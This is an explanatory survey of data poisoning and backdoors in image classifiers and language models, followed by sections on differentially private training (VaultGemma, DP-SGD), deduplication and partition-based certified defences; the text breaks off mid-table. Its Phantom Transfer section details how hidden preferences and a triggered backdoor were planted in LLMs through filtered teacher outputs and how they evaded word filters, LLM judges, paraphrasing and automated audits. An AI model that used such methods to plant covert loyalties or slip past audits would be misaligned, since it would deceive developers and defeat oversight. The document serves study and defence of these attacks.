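Later attacks targeted the representations of neural networks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned pictures with no visible trigger. It tested spectral signatures on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and the algorithm was allowed to flag up to 135. For most pairs of classes, the algorithm flagged no poisoned pictures, even though the researchers had told it which class to search.

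Qi and colleagues designed an attack to reduce the separation between the representations of poisoned and clean pictures. Some pictures with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and must also use the rest of the picture. This moves the representations of poisoned pictures closer to those of clean ones. The attacker also varies and weakens the trigger in the training data, so that the poisoned pictures don't form a cluster, and uses it at full strength only on the finished model. The attacker needs to control only a small part of the data, not the training process.

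### Phantom Transfer

All the attacks described above rely on a trigger or on carefully altered samples. A different kind of attack grew out of subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that a model could pick up a preference for owls from training on strings of random numbers generated by a model with that preference. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed of limited use to an attacker.

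In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect across model families, using ordinary text. They started with 52,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions for fine-tuning. They had a "teacher" model, either Google's Gemma 3 12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answer the prompts, instructing it to be brief and to write with love for a certain target. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

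The researchers then removed every visible reference to the target. About 100 search patterns per target caught words such as "Parliament" and "sterling". GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining answer three times for any sign of favour towards the target, and the researchers discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. The answers that passed look like ordinary training data for a concise assistant. For instance, when asked to explain what an API is, the pro-British teacher answered "A software intermediary."

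The researchers fine-tuned four "student" models on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. To measure the attack success rate, they asked each student 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on the poisoned answers often named it, in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, while students trained on equally short answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never did. The main exception was GPT-4.1 as a pro-Stalin teacher, possibly because it refused to take on that role.

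The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In a further test with 20,000 answers from Gemma, the pro-Reagan data produced a success rate of 96 per cent in Qwen3 14B, 74 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 6 per cent in Gemma 4 12B. With 30 public figures as targets, some preferences transferred strongly and others hardly at all. The attack worked for more of these targets when the student model was larger.

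#### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences on the data. One was a control that removed a random tenth of the samples. Two removed samples with unusually frequent words, and two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. Each pair had a basic version and an informed one. The informed word filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset. The informed judge received the identities of the target and the teacher, an exact description of how the attack worked, and examples of what to look for. Another defence used GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every answer.

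Four more defences searched for outliers among the samples' representations: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, a general-purpose method. The last defence was a classifier that the researchers had trained on actual poisoned samples for all four targets, which no real defender would have.

The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on Gemma's answers. Removing samples at random leaves the share of poisoned samples unchanged, so the first row approximates the success rate without a defence.

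| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78 | 66 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, basic | 84 | 72 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, informed | 84 | 68 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge, basic | 62 | 74 | 47 | 34 |
| Judge, informed | 68 | 46 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 24 | 32 | 22 | 52 |
| Activation clustering | 64 | 56 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 78 | 72 | 65 | 36 |
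| SPECTRE | 82 | 56 | 57 | 36 |
| Isolation forest | 68 | 50 | 76 | 32 |
| Classifier trained on poison | 56 | 34 | 0 | 36 |

Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance. Even so, no defence stopped the attack for all four targets. The word filters and judges flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned samples, about the same share as in clean data.

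Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three of the four targets in GPT-4.1 Mini, although Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. It had less effect in the larger GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 64 to 44 per cent for Catholicism, from 80 to 60 for Reagan, from 33 to 8 for Stalin and from 50 to 44 for the United Kingdom.

The results for the four outlier detectors are less informative than they look. These methods search for a minority that differs from a clean majority, but here every sample was poisoned. The researchers also took the representations from a general-purpose model of sentence meaning, whereas Chen, Tran and their colleagues took them from the network trained on the poisoned data, and that training amplifies the signal. The informed judge's failure is stronger evidence, because the judge had a full description of the attack. The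 classifier's low accuracy also shows how faint the signal is. It sorted samples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

Nobody knows what carries the preference. Some of the samples that the informed judge removed from the pro-British data sound British, such as a message of sympathy that begins "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party checklist that includes "Bin liners". But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 Mini still named the United Kingdom more than half the time after training on a paraphrased version of the data, in which the bin liners became trash bags. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording and framing with particular subjects, and that different models learn many of the same associations. In support,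 they found that open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more freedom, produced much stronger poison than prompts with only a few reasonable answers.

#### How much poison it takes

The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, the success rate depended on the percentage of poison, and 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In pretraining, by contrast, 250 documents were enough for any size of dataset. Someone who can only post comments on web pages could therefore hardly use this attack. More likely attackers are a supplier who sells a complete fine-tuning dataset and the operator of a model whose answers others use as training data. The dependence on percentage also suggests that a developer could weaken the attack by mixing data from independent suppliers, although nobody has tested this as a defence.

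The researchers chose the attack because they were worried about "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly works for someone's interests, but the preferences they planted, such as naming Reagan as a favourite, were much milder. They did not test objectives such as writing worse code, and short answers do not suit every purpose. They also did not test whether human readers could spot the poisoned samples, although the samples looked harmless to the researchers.

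#### Audits of the trained models

The researchers then audited the trained student models. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being audited and another judges the conversation, gave the poisoned models almost the same scores as a clean one. Simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. GPT-5, used to judge whether something was off in the replies, flagged 100 per cent of the evaluations of pro-Reagan models, but also 30 per cent of those of the clean model. The researchers also tried starting the model's reply with words such as "My loyalty is to" and letting it continue, with mixed results.

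Direct questions to the finished model therefore detected the plain version of the attack better than any data filter, if the developer can tolerate false alarms. An attacker can evade such questions by adding a trigger. To make a backdoored version, Draganov and colleagues had Gemma rewrite the prompts with a hidden fondness for Reagan and answer them with a hidden fondness for Catholicism. They filtered out references to both and mixed 25,000 of these samples with 25,000 clean ones. The student models then mentioned Catholicism more often when a question about religion also mentioned Reagan. This backdoor survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. Direct questions and prepared openings were much less successful at exposing it, presumably because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to mention Reagan.

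### Attacks that detectors still stop

Most published attacks are cruder than Phantom Transfer, and the same word filter and judge caught several of them. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, the basic versions of both defences flagged every sample that contained the odd trigger word "BadMagick". The informed versions also flagged every sample in a dataset of facts about Hitler, designed to make a model adopt his persona. The informed judge caught a dataset about Israeli dishes that the informed word filter missed. In another test, a judge given the attacker's code removed all 1,035 samples that contained an encoded message and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

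For images, how well a detector works depends on the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared several detectors on CIFAR-10. In one test, 1.5 per cent of the training images were poisoned and mislabelled, and the network correctly classified only 20 per cent of images with the trigger. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left this figure at about 20 per cent, and spectral signatures raised it to 31 per cent. A 2021 method, which looks for samples whose removal doesn't harm accuracy on the others, raised it to 86 per cent, roughly the level for ordinary images. When the attacker altered images but left their labels correct, spectral signatures restored accuracy to more than 85 per cent in some tests.

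Some defences detect poison during training rather than beforehand. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. When they trained a network from scratch on 500 such samples and the rest of CIFAR-10, only 8 per cent of the 500 were responsible for the attack's success. These samples had gradients unlike those of others in their class, so repeatedly dropping samples with isolated gradients during training made the attacks much less successful and reduced accuracy only slightly.

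Researchers are still adapting the older methods too. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code, after finding that every attack it tested had a 100 per cent success rate, even when only 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

### Limits on any detector

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work without an assumption about how poison differs from ordinary data. To support this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and left the labels unchanged. The classifier trained on this data tended to label pictures of other things "cat" if they included a hat. Cats in hats are plausible pictures with correct labels, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them. ImageNet has such shortcuts even without an attack.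 For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier label it "tennis ball".

On this view, a trigger is one more feature of the data, and a detector has to rely on an assumption about how it differs from other features. The assumption may be that poisoned samples form a separate cluster, that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned samples doesn't help the model with clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

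Khaddaj and colleagues chose an assumption that would be costly to violate: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on samples with a certain feature when the training set contains k other samples with it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more such sample helps. An effective backdoor must be strong in this sense, because the model goes from ignoring the trigger to obeying it after a small number of samples. If some natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better backdoor. To estimate strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of the data. In eight tests, triggers had reduced accuracy to between 11 and 76 per cent. Removing the highest-scoring samples and retraining brought it back to between 83 and 85 per cent, and accuracy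 on ordinary pictures fell by about 2 or 3 points.

Nobody could afford to train a large language model 100,000 times. The assumption also doesn't fit the plain version of Phantom Transfer, which has no trigger and spreads its signal over the whole dataset. But the argument doesn't rule out detectors that use information from outside the data, such as who supplied each sample.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved stricter limits for a more powerful attacker, one who trains the model. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

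One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company builds a signature check into the classifier, which changes its answer when the application contains a hidden valid signature. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, assuming signatures are hard to forge. This works for any classifier, but only against someone who can query the model and cannot inspect its weights.

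In two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, a backdoor can provably withstand full inspection. The company training the model uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient program can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proofs depend on two mathematical problems being hard to solve. One is finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and the other is finding a planted clique (a group of points secretly connected to one another in a random network). Cryptographers widely believe that both are hard, but nobody has proved it.

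These proofs of full undetectability don't extend to deep networks such as language models, or to attackers who can only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, and cited spectral signatures as the reason. Their results matter more to an organisation that obtains a model from someone it doesn't trust, because a scan that finds nothing can't rule out a backdoor. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since they showed that the signature-based one can persist through it. One remedy they discuss is for the company training the model to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers it didn't choose. The customer would have to arrange this before training began.

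## VaultGemma: a language model trained with differential privacy from the start

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight language model with a billion parameters. It was the first open model of that size trained with differential privacy (DP) throughout pretraining. DP limits the influence of every record, including an attacker's, without assuming how harmful data differs from the rest, as a detector of poisoned samples must.

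### Training with clipping and noise

The simplest plan would be to train a model in the ordinary way and add random noise to the finished weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why this doesn't work. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one record, but nobody has a useful upper limit on how much one record can change the final weights of a neural network. Noise chosen for the worst case would ruin the model. They therefore limited each record's effect during training, with an algorithm called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It repeats six steps:

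1. The program picks a random batch. Every record has the same small probability, q, of entering it, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length ‖g‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a fixed limit C, the program scales it down to length C. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C).
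4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to each entry of the sum. These numbers come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ × C. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, as in ordinary training.
6. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

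Take a model with two weights, a batch of three emails, C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Email | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Third | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 1.2). If the noise happens to be (0.5, −0.9), the noisy sum is (0.8, 0.3), and dividing by three gives about (0.27, 0.10). With a learning rate of 0.1, the program lowers the first weight by 0.027 and the second by 0.010.

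Without clipping, Ana's email would have supplied nearly all of the sum. Clipping limits the change her email can make to a length of 1, and the noise is about that large, so someone who sees the new weights can't tell with any confidence whether her email was in the batch. The noise also distorts the gradient, which mostly concerned the second weight after clipping but mostly concerns the first once the noise is added.

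One training step reveals little, but training takes thousands of steps. Random sampling limits the leakage because Ana's email is absent from most batches and an observer doesn't know which ones. Abadi and colleagues invented the moments accountant, which gives a much tighter upper bound on the total epsilon than adding up the epsilons of all the steps. It tracks the probability distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a result is with a record than without it. The loss is positive at some steps and negative at others, so the total epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

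For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1 per cent of the data in each batch, the best earlier method gave an epsilon of 9.34 and the moments accountant gave 1.26. With an epsilon of 9.34, one record could multiply the probability of a result by about 11,400. With 1.26, it could do so by about 3.5. The training run is the same in both cases, but the moments accountant proves a tighter bound. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the training method, has the final weights and controls every other record.

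### VaultGemma's training run

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google applied DP-SGD to a language model. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B, split into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The resulting guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

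These figures show how often training used each sequence on average:

100,000 × 517,989 / 12.7 billion ≈ 4.1

A given sequence entered about four batches out of 100,000. Random sampling makes batch sizes vary, which is a problem for chips that work best on batches of fixed size. The team padded the small batches, trimmed the large ones, and accounted for this in its privacy calculation.

#### Why the batches are so large

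Private training needs a very large batch, here half a million sequences, because the amount of noise added in step 4 doesn't depend on the number of records in the batch, while the sum of their gradients grows with every record. After the division in step 5, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σ × C / B, where B is the batch size. For VaultGemma this is about 0.0000012 × C. The length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so with a billion weights it is about 0.04 × C. With a batch of 1,024 and the same multiplier, it would be about 19 × C, far longer than the average of the clipped gradients, which can't exceed C. A smaller batch would allow a lower multiplier, but not nearly low enough to make up the difference.

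Larger batches stop helping eventually. Abadi and colleagues proved that, when each record takes part in training often enough, the noise multiplier has to grow in proportion to q × √T / ε, where T is the number of steps. Since q is the batch size divided by the number of records N, the noise on each weight is then proportional to

√T / (N × ε)

From that point on, the batch size no longer affects the noise, so a developer who wants less noise for the same number of steps must find more data or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

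#### How to divide the computing power

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these trade-offs in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained models to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise and seven model designs with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They then used the results to estimate the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps.

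McKenna and colleagues found that, with an epsilon between 1 and 10, a good ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, instead of the usual 20. A developer with enough computing power for an ordinary model of 10 billion parameters should train a private one of only about 100 million, and use the remaining computing power for larger batches and more steps. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which provides no meaningful formal protection, the best ratio was closer to the one for an epsilon of 1 than to the one for training without noise.

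With differential privacy, more computing power also stops helping sooner. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the loss levelled off at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. To train a billion-parameter model well, the researchers suggest using 10²³ operations, data from a billion people and an epsilon of about 10.

VaultGemma fits this pattern. It processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, or about 53,000 per parameter. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train an ordinary model of roughly 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The scaling laws seem reliable. Google refined the method before using it and predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1 per cent, even though the original experiments used smaller models and a different training task.

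### Memorisation and quality

To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma team took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They counted a continuation as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10 per cent. VaultGemma produced no matches. All the other Gemma models had detectable rates of memorisation, including Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture with an otherwise similar recipe.

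A test like this can't find text that a model would reproduce only very rarely, or show whether the model can supply a telephone number in a new sentence. Only the DP guarantee therefore rules out undetected memorisation of a single sequence, while the test checks that the training worked as intended. Low quality alone wouldn't explain the test result, because GPT-2, which does about as well as VaultGemma on standard benchmarks, leaked hundreds of passages in the study by Carlini and colleagues.

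Training with differential privacy greatly reduces the model's quality. The table shows percentage scores for VaultGemma, Google's non-private model of the same size, and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice questions on school science, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, and TriviaQA tests knowledge of facts.

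| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude in Google's announcement of VaultGemma that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. This overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where it scores well below GPT-2. However, some of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than from privacy.

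TriviaQA shows the largest relative loss, as one would expect. Differential privacy prevents the model from reliably learning a fact that appears in only one sequence, whether it is a stranger's telephone number or the name of a minor composer.

As of late 2026, no language model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been trained with differential privacy from the start. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining.

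### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it.

Under the group rule for DP, protection weakens quickly as more training sequences contain the same information. With an epsilon of 2, one sequence containing Ana's telephone number can raise the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to at most 0.07 per cent. Two sequences raise the limit to 0.5 per cent, three to 4 per cent and four to 30 per cent. With five, the formula sets no limit. The real chance may be far lower, but the guarantee gives Ana little protection once her number appears in four or five sequences.

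The way Google prepared the text makes such repetition more likely. Its program could split a long document across several sequences, so one court judgment about Ana might count as a dozen records. Google also sampled documents from its better sources more often, up to seven times each, and under the guarantee each copy is a separate record. For a document with seven copies, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4.

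A guarantee for each person would solve this problem by covering everything that person contributed. Sinha and McKenna call it the better choice where developers know which data belongs to which user, as Google does with its phone keyboard. This information is rarely available for web pages. Other people also wrote much of the web text about Ana, so even a guarantee for each author would not cover that text. Grouping the 12.7 billion sequences by person would also lower the model's quality, because it would leave far fewer records, and fewer records require more noise for the same epsilon.

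### Missing facts and invented ones

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that when privately trained models haven't learned a fact, they tend to state something false rather than leave it out. The researchers had models write Wikipedia articles from a title. They then split each text into single claims and used a language model to check the claims against the real article.

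For articles on artificial intelligence, 43 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 52 per cent for Gemma 3 1B and 28 per cent for GPT-2. For articles on other sciences, the figures were 40, 50 and 39 per cent. The second comparison is more worrying because VaultGemma was only about as accurate as GPT-2, even though it had probably trained on these articles. GPT-2 could not have, because Wikipedia's editors created them all after 2020.

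Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its pretraining data. On the new AI articles, the share of supported claims was 38 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 34 per cent with an epsilon of 16 and 32 per cent with an epsilon of 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored slightly above 32 per cent. Students who rated a sample of the claims by hand also judged the private model less accurate on the better articles. What GPT-J had learned in pretraining seemed unaffected.

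One likely reason is that noise flattens a model's predictions, spreading probability from the correct next token to more alternatives, some of them plausible but wrong.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and made 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with an epsilon of 13 or less the model learned none of them, even after 900 appearances. The experiment used only five facts for each frequency, and its thresholds can't hold for training in general. VaultGemma has a much smaller epsilon and still answers 11 per cent of trivia questions, presumably because enormous batches reduce the effect of the noise. Small datasets, such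 as a hospital's few thousand records, don't allow such batches, so a private model fine-tuned on them may fail to learn even facts that recur often.

### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Because private pretraining is so demanding, most researchers apply DP only to fine-tuning. They take a model trained on web data without DP and fine-tune it on the sensitive data with DP-SGD. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey of the field, reports only modest losses in quality for several language models trained this way.

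Starting from a pretrained model can make private training much more accurate. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022), a critique of this approach, cites results for ImageNet. Private training from scratch classified about 39 per cent of the images correctly with an epsilon of 8. Another team started from a model trained on four billion web images and reached 86.8 per cent with an epsilon of 1, which is close to the best results without privacy.

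#### The objection

Tramèr and colleagues object mainly to calling such a model private, since the pretraining data gets "absolutely no privacy". They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with a very strong privacy guarantee, an epsilon of 0.1. A customer called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his telephone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that it has broken no promise, because the number came from a web page, not his messages. Peter W. is a real person, however, and GPT-2 does reproduce his number, which he had once included in a report to the government.

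People's information also ends up on the web without their choosing to put it there. GPT-2's training data included the log of a private group chat about politics, whose members probably didn't know anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and colleagues accept that whoever published such data caused the first leak, but argue that a model spreads it to people who would never have found the page. They fear that calling these models private will make the public lose trust in DP even where it does protect everyone, such as in a census.

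The VaultGemma team make the same argument for private pretraining: DP in fine-tuning can't erase what a model has already memorised, and the risk of leaking it is greatest for open-weight models.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the reported gains would carry over to truly sensitive data. Every category in CIFAR-10, a common test of private fine-tuning, also occurs in ImageNet, a common choice for the public pretraining. A model that already recognises cats and aeroplanes has little left to learn from the private pictures, whereas medical records may look quite unlike anything on the web. Later evidence is more encouraging, as another team privately fine-tuned models on chest X-rays and came close to non-private accuracy. But they didn't train a private model from scratch for comparison, so the benefit of the public data is unknown. A third objection is that the best pretrained models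 are too large for a phone, so people who use them have to send their own data to a company's servers, where DP in training doesn't protect that data.

#### The practical case

The parties to this dispute agree on the mathematics. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) argues that a bank or hospital that downloads a public model can't change how it was trained, but can control whether its own records leak. Sinha, who also worked on VaultGemma, defines the goal narrowly, as protecting a particular fine-tuning dataset from extraction. That is a sound reason to fine-tune privately, but it doesn't justify advertising the finished model as private without saying whose data the guarantee covers.

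Noor and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that private fine-tuning achieves this goal. They inserted 800 email addresses and telephone numbers into a dataset of 75,000 examples, each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models on the result. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether it supplied that address or number. The table shows the lowest tested number of copies at which a model revealed at least half of the items.

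| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping without noise | DP-SGD, epsilon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never |

With DP-SGD, none of the models revealed a single item, even one with 50 copies. Clipping alone helped in two of the models, but only the noise stopped the leak. DP-SGD protected repeated data much better than its formal guarantee implies, at least against the attacks in the study. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee, so for 50 copies and an epsilon of 5 the factor is e²⁵⁰, which is too large to rule out any leak. The study didn't test attackers with access to the weights, who might do better. VaultGemma's resistance to ordinary fine-tuning is similarly surprising, since its guarantee covers only its pretraining data.

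A study at the software company JetBrains also found more protection than the theory guarantees. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a code-completion model with four billion parameters on the company's own code. Their epsilon was about 30, which allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about ten trillion. Even so, a membership inference attack had an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a model fine-tuned without DP. On a measure of how closely completions match the real code, the model scored 74.8 with DP and 75.3 without it, compared with 69.3 before fine-tuning.

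However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of DP from that of the amount of data. The private model trained on 80,000 examples before it used up its privacy budget, while the other trained on eight million. Separating the two effects would have required a non-private model trained on the same 80,000 examples.

#### Methods that add less noise

Fine-tuning can also reduce the noise by changing fewer numbers. Both Noor and Grigorenko used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so the noise vector has far fewer entries. In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune briefly with DP-SGD and record how the weights move. They then identify the few directions in which the weights move most, and confine both the gradients and the noise to those directions. Each phase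 uses part of the epsilon. They report results close to those of non-private fine-tuning and better than those of earlier private methods.

Such claims call for some caution. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) retested 11 recent techniques for private training, all of which their inventors had said improved on the best existing results. All 11 performed as described in the original experiments, but only seven fully delivered the promised improvement with other datasets or network designs. The papers behind the weaker techniques often reported a single training run or only a few tasks. The random noise makes results vary between runs, so a lucky run can look like progress. Private training can also take 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, which discourages researchers from repeating it. The study tested only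 image classifiers, and nobody seems to have done the same for language models.

### Deduplication and filtering

Developers can reduce memorisation with less compute than differentially private training needs by removing repeated text from the training data (deduplication) and filtering out personal information. Both methods change the data before training starts, and neither adds noise to the gradients.

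Deduplication works because models mostly memorise text that appears often in their training data. Noor and colleagues cite a study by Nikhil Kandpal and others, which found a strong relationship between how many times a sequence occurs in the training data and how often the model generates it. Noor and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, as each of the four models they tested with ordinary fine-tuning revealed fewer than half of the items that appeared five times or fewer.

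But deduplication doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorise the copy that remains. GPT-2 memorised some strings that appeared in only one document. Deduplication also misses information that is repeated in different words. If Ana's number appears in five differently worded emails, a program that looks for matching passages will keep all five.

Filtering has a similar weakness, since it removes only what the filter recognises. Google applied the same filters for personal and sensitive data to the training text of Gemma 2 and VaultGemma, but only Gemma 2 memorised a detectable amount of it.

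Deduplication and filtering are still useful to a developer who can't accept the quality loss of private pretraining. They also make DP more effective. Removing each duplicate brings the number of records about a person closer to the single record that the guarantee assumes. The one-page text about Ana went into VaultGemma's data seven times. If Google had used each document only once, that text would have had the full protection of an epsilon of 2.

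## Partitioned training and provable limits on poisoning

Training with differential privacy (DP) limits each record's effect by clipping its gradient and adding noise. A developer can also train many separate models, let each record reach only one of them, and have the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned record can then change at most one vote, so the developer can calculate from the vote counts how many poisoned records the vote can withstand.

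### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence of this kind for classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. The program computes a hash of each training sample and uses it to assign the sample to one of k parts. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. With 50 parts, a picture whose pixels add up to 12,345 goes into part 45.
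2. The program trains one model on each part.
3. Every model classifies the new input.
4. The class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in the numbered list of classes wins.

The hash must depend only on the sample. If the program assigned samples to the parts in turn, an attacker could insert one sample at the front, shift all the others to different parts and so change every model. With a hash, adding or removing a sample changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sorted the samples in each part and fixed the random numbers used in training.

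Suppose 100 models vote on a picture of a traffic sign. Sixty vote for "stop", 30 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. At worst, each poisoned sample turns one vote for "stop" into a vote for "speed limit". After 14 such changes, "stop" still leads by 46 to 44. After 15, both have 45 votes and the tie rule decides. After 16, "speed limit" wins. The vote therefore withstands 15 poisoned samples if "stop" comes first in the list of classes, and 14 if it doesn't. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂, the number of samples the vote withstands is

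r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if the rival would. The smallest r over all the rivals is the certificate for that input. If the attacker alters an existing sample, this counts as one removal and one insertion, because the altered sample may have a different hash and end up in another part.

The certificate requires no assumption about what poison looks like, so disguising it doesn't help an attacker. It also holds against an attacker who knows the hash and puts each poisoned sample in a different part. The developer doesn't need clean data to compute it. If the vote is 60 to 30 after training on suspect data, and the attacker inserted no more than 14 samples, then training on clean data would have given the same answer.

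According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. For a backdoor, the input to which the guarantee applies is the image with the trigger on it.

### The cost in accuracy

Even if all k models agree, about k/2 poisoned samples can overturn the vote. A stronger guarantee therefore needs more models, which leaves each with less training data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of inserted or removed samples at which half of the test pictures were still guaranteed a correct answer.

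| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Samples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
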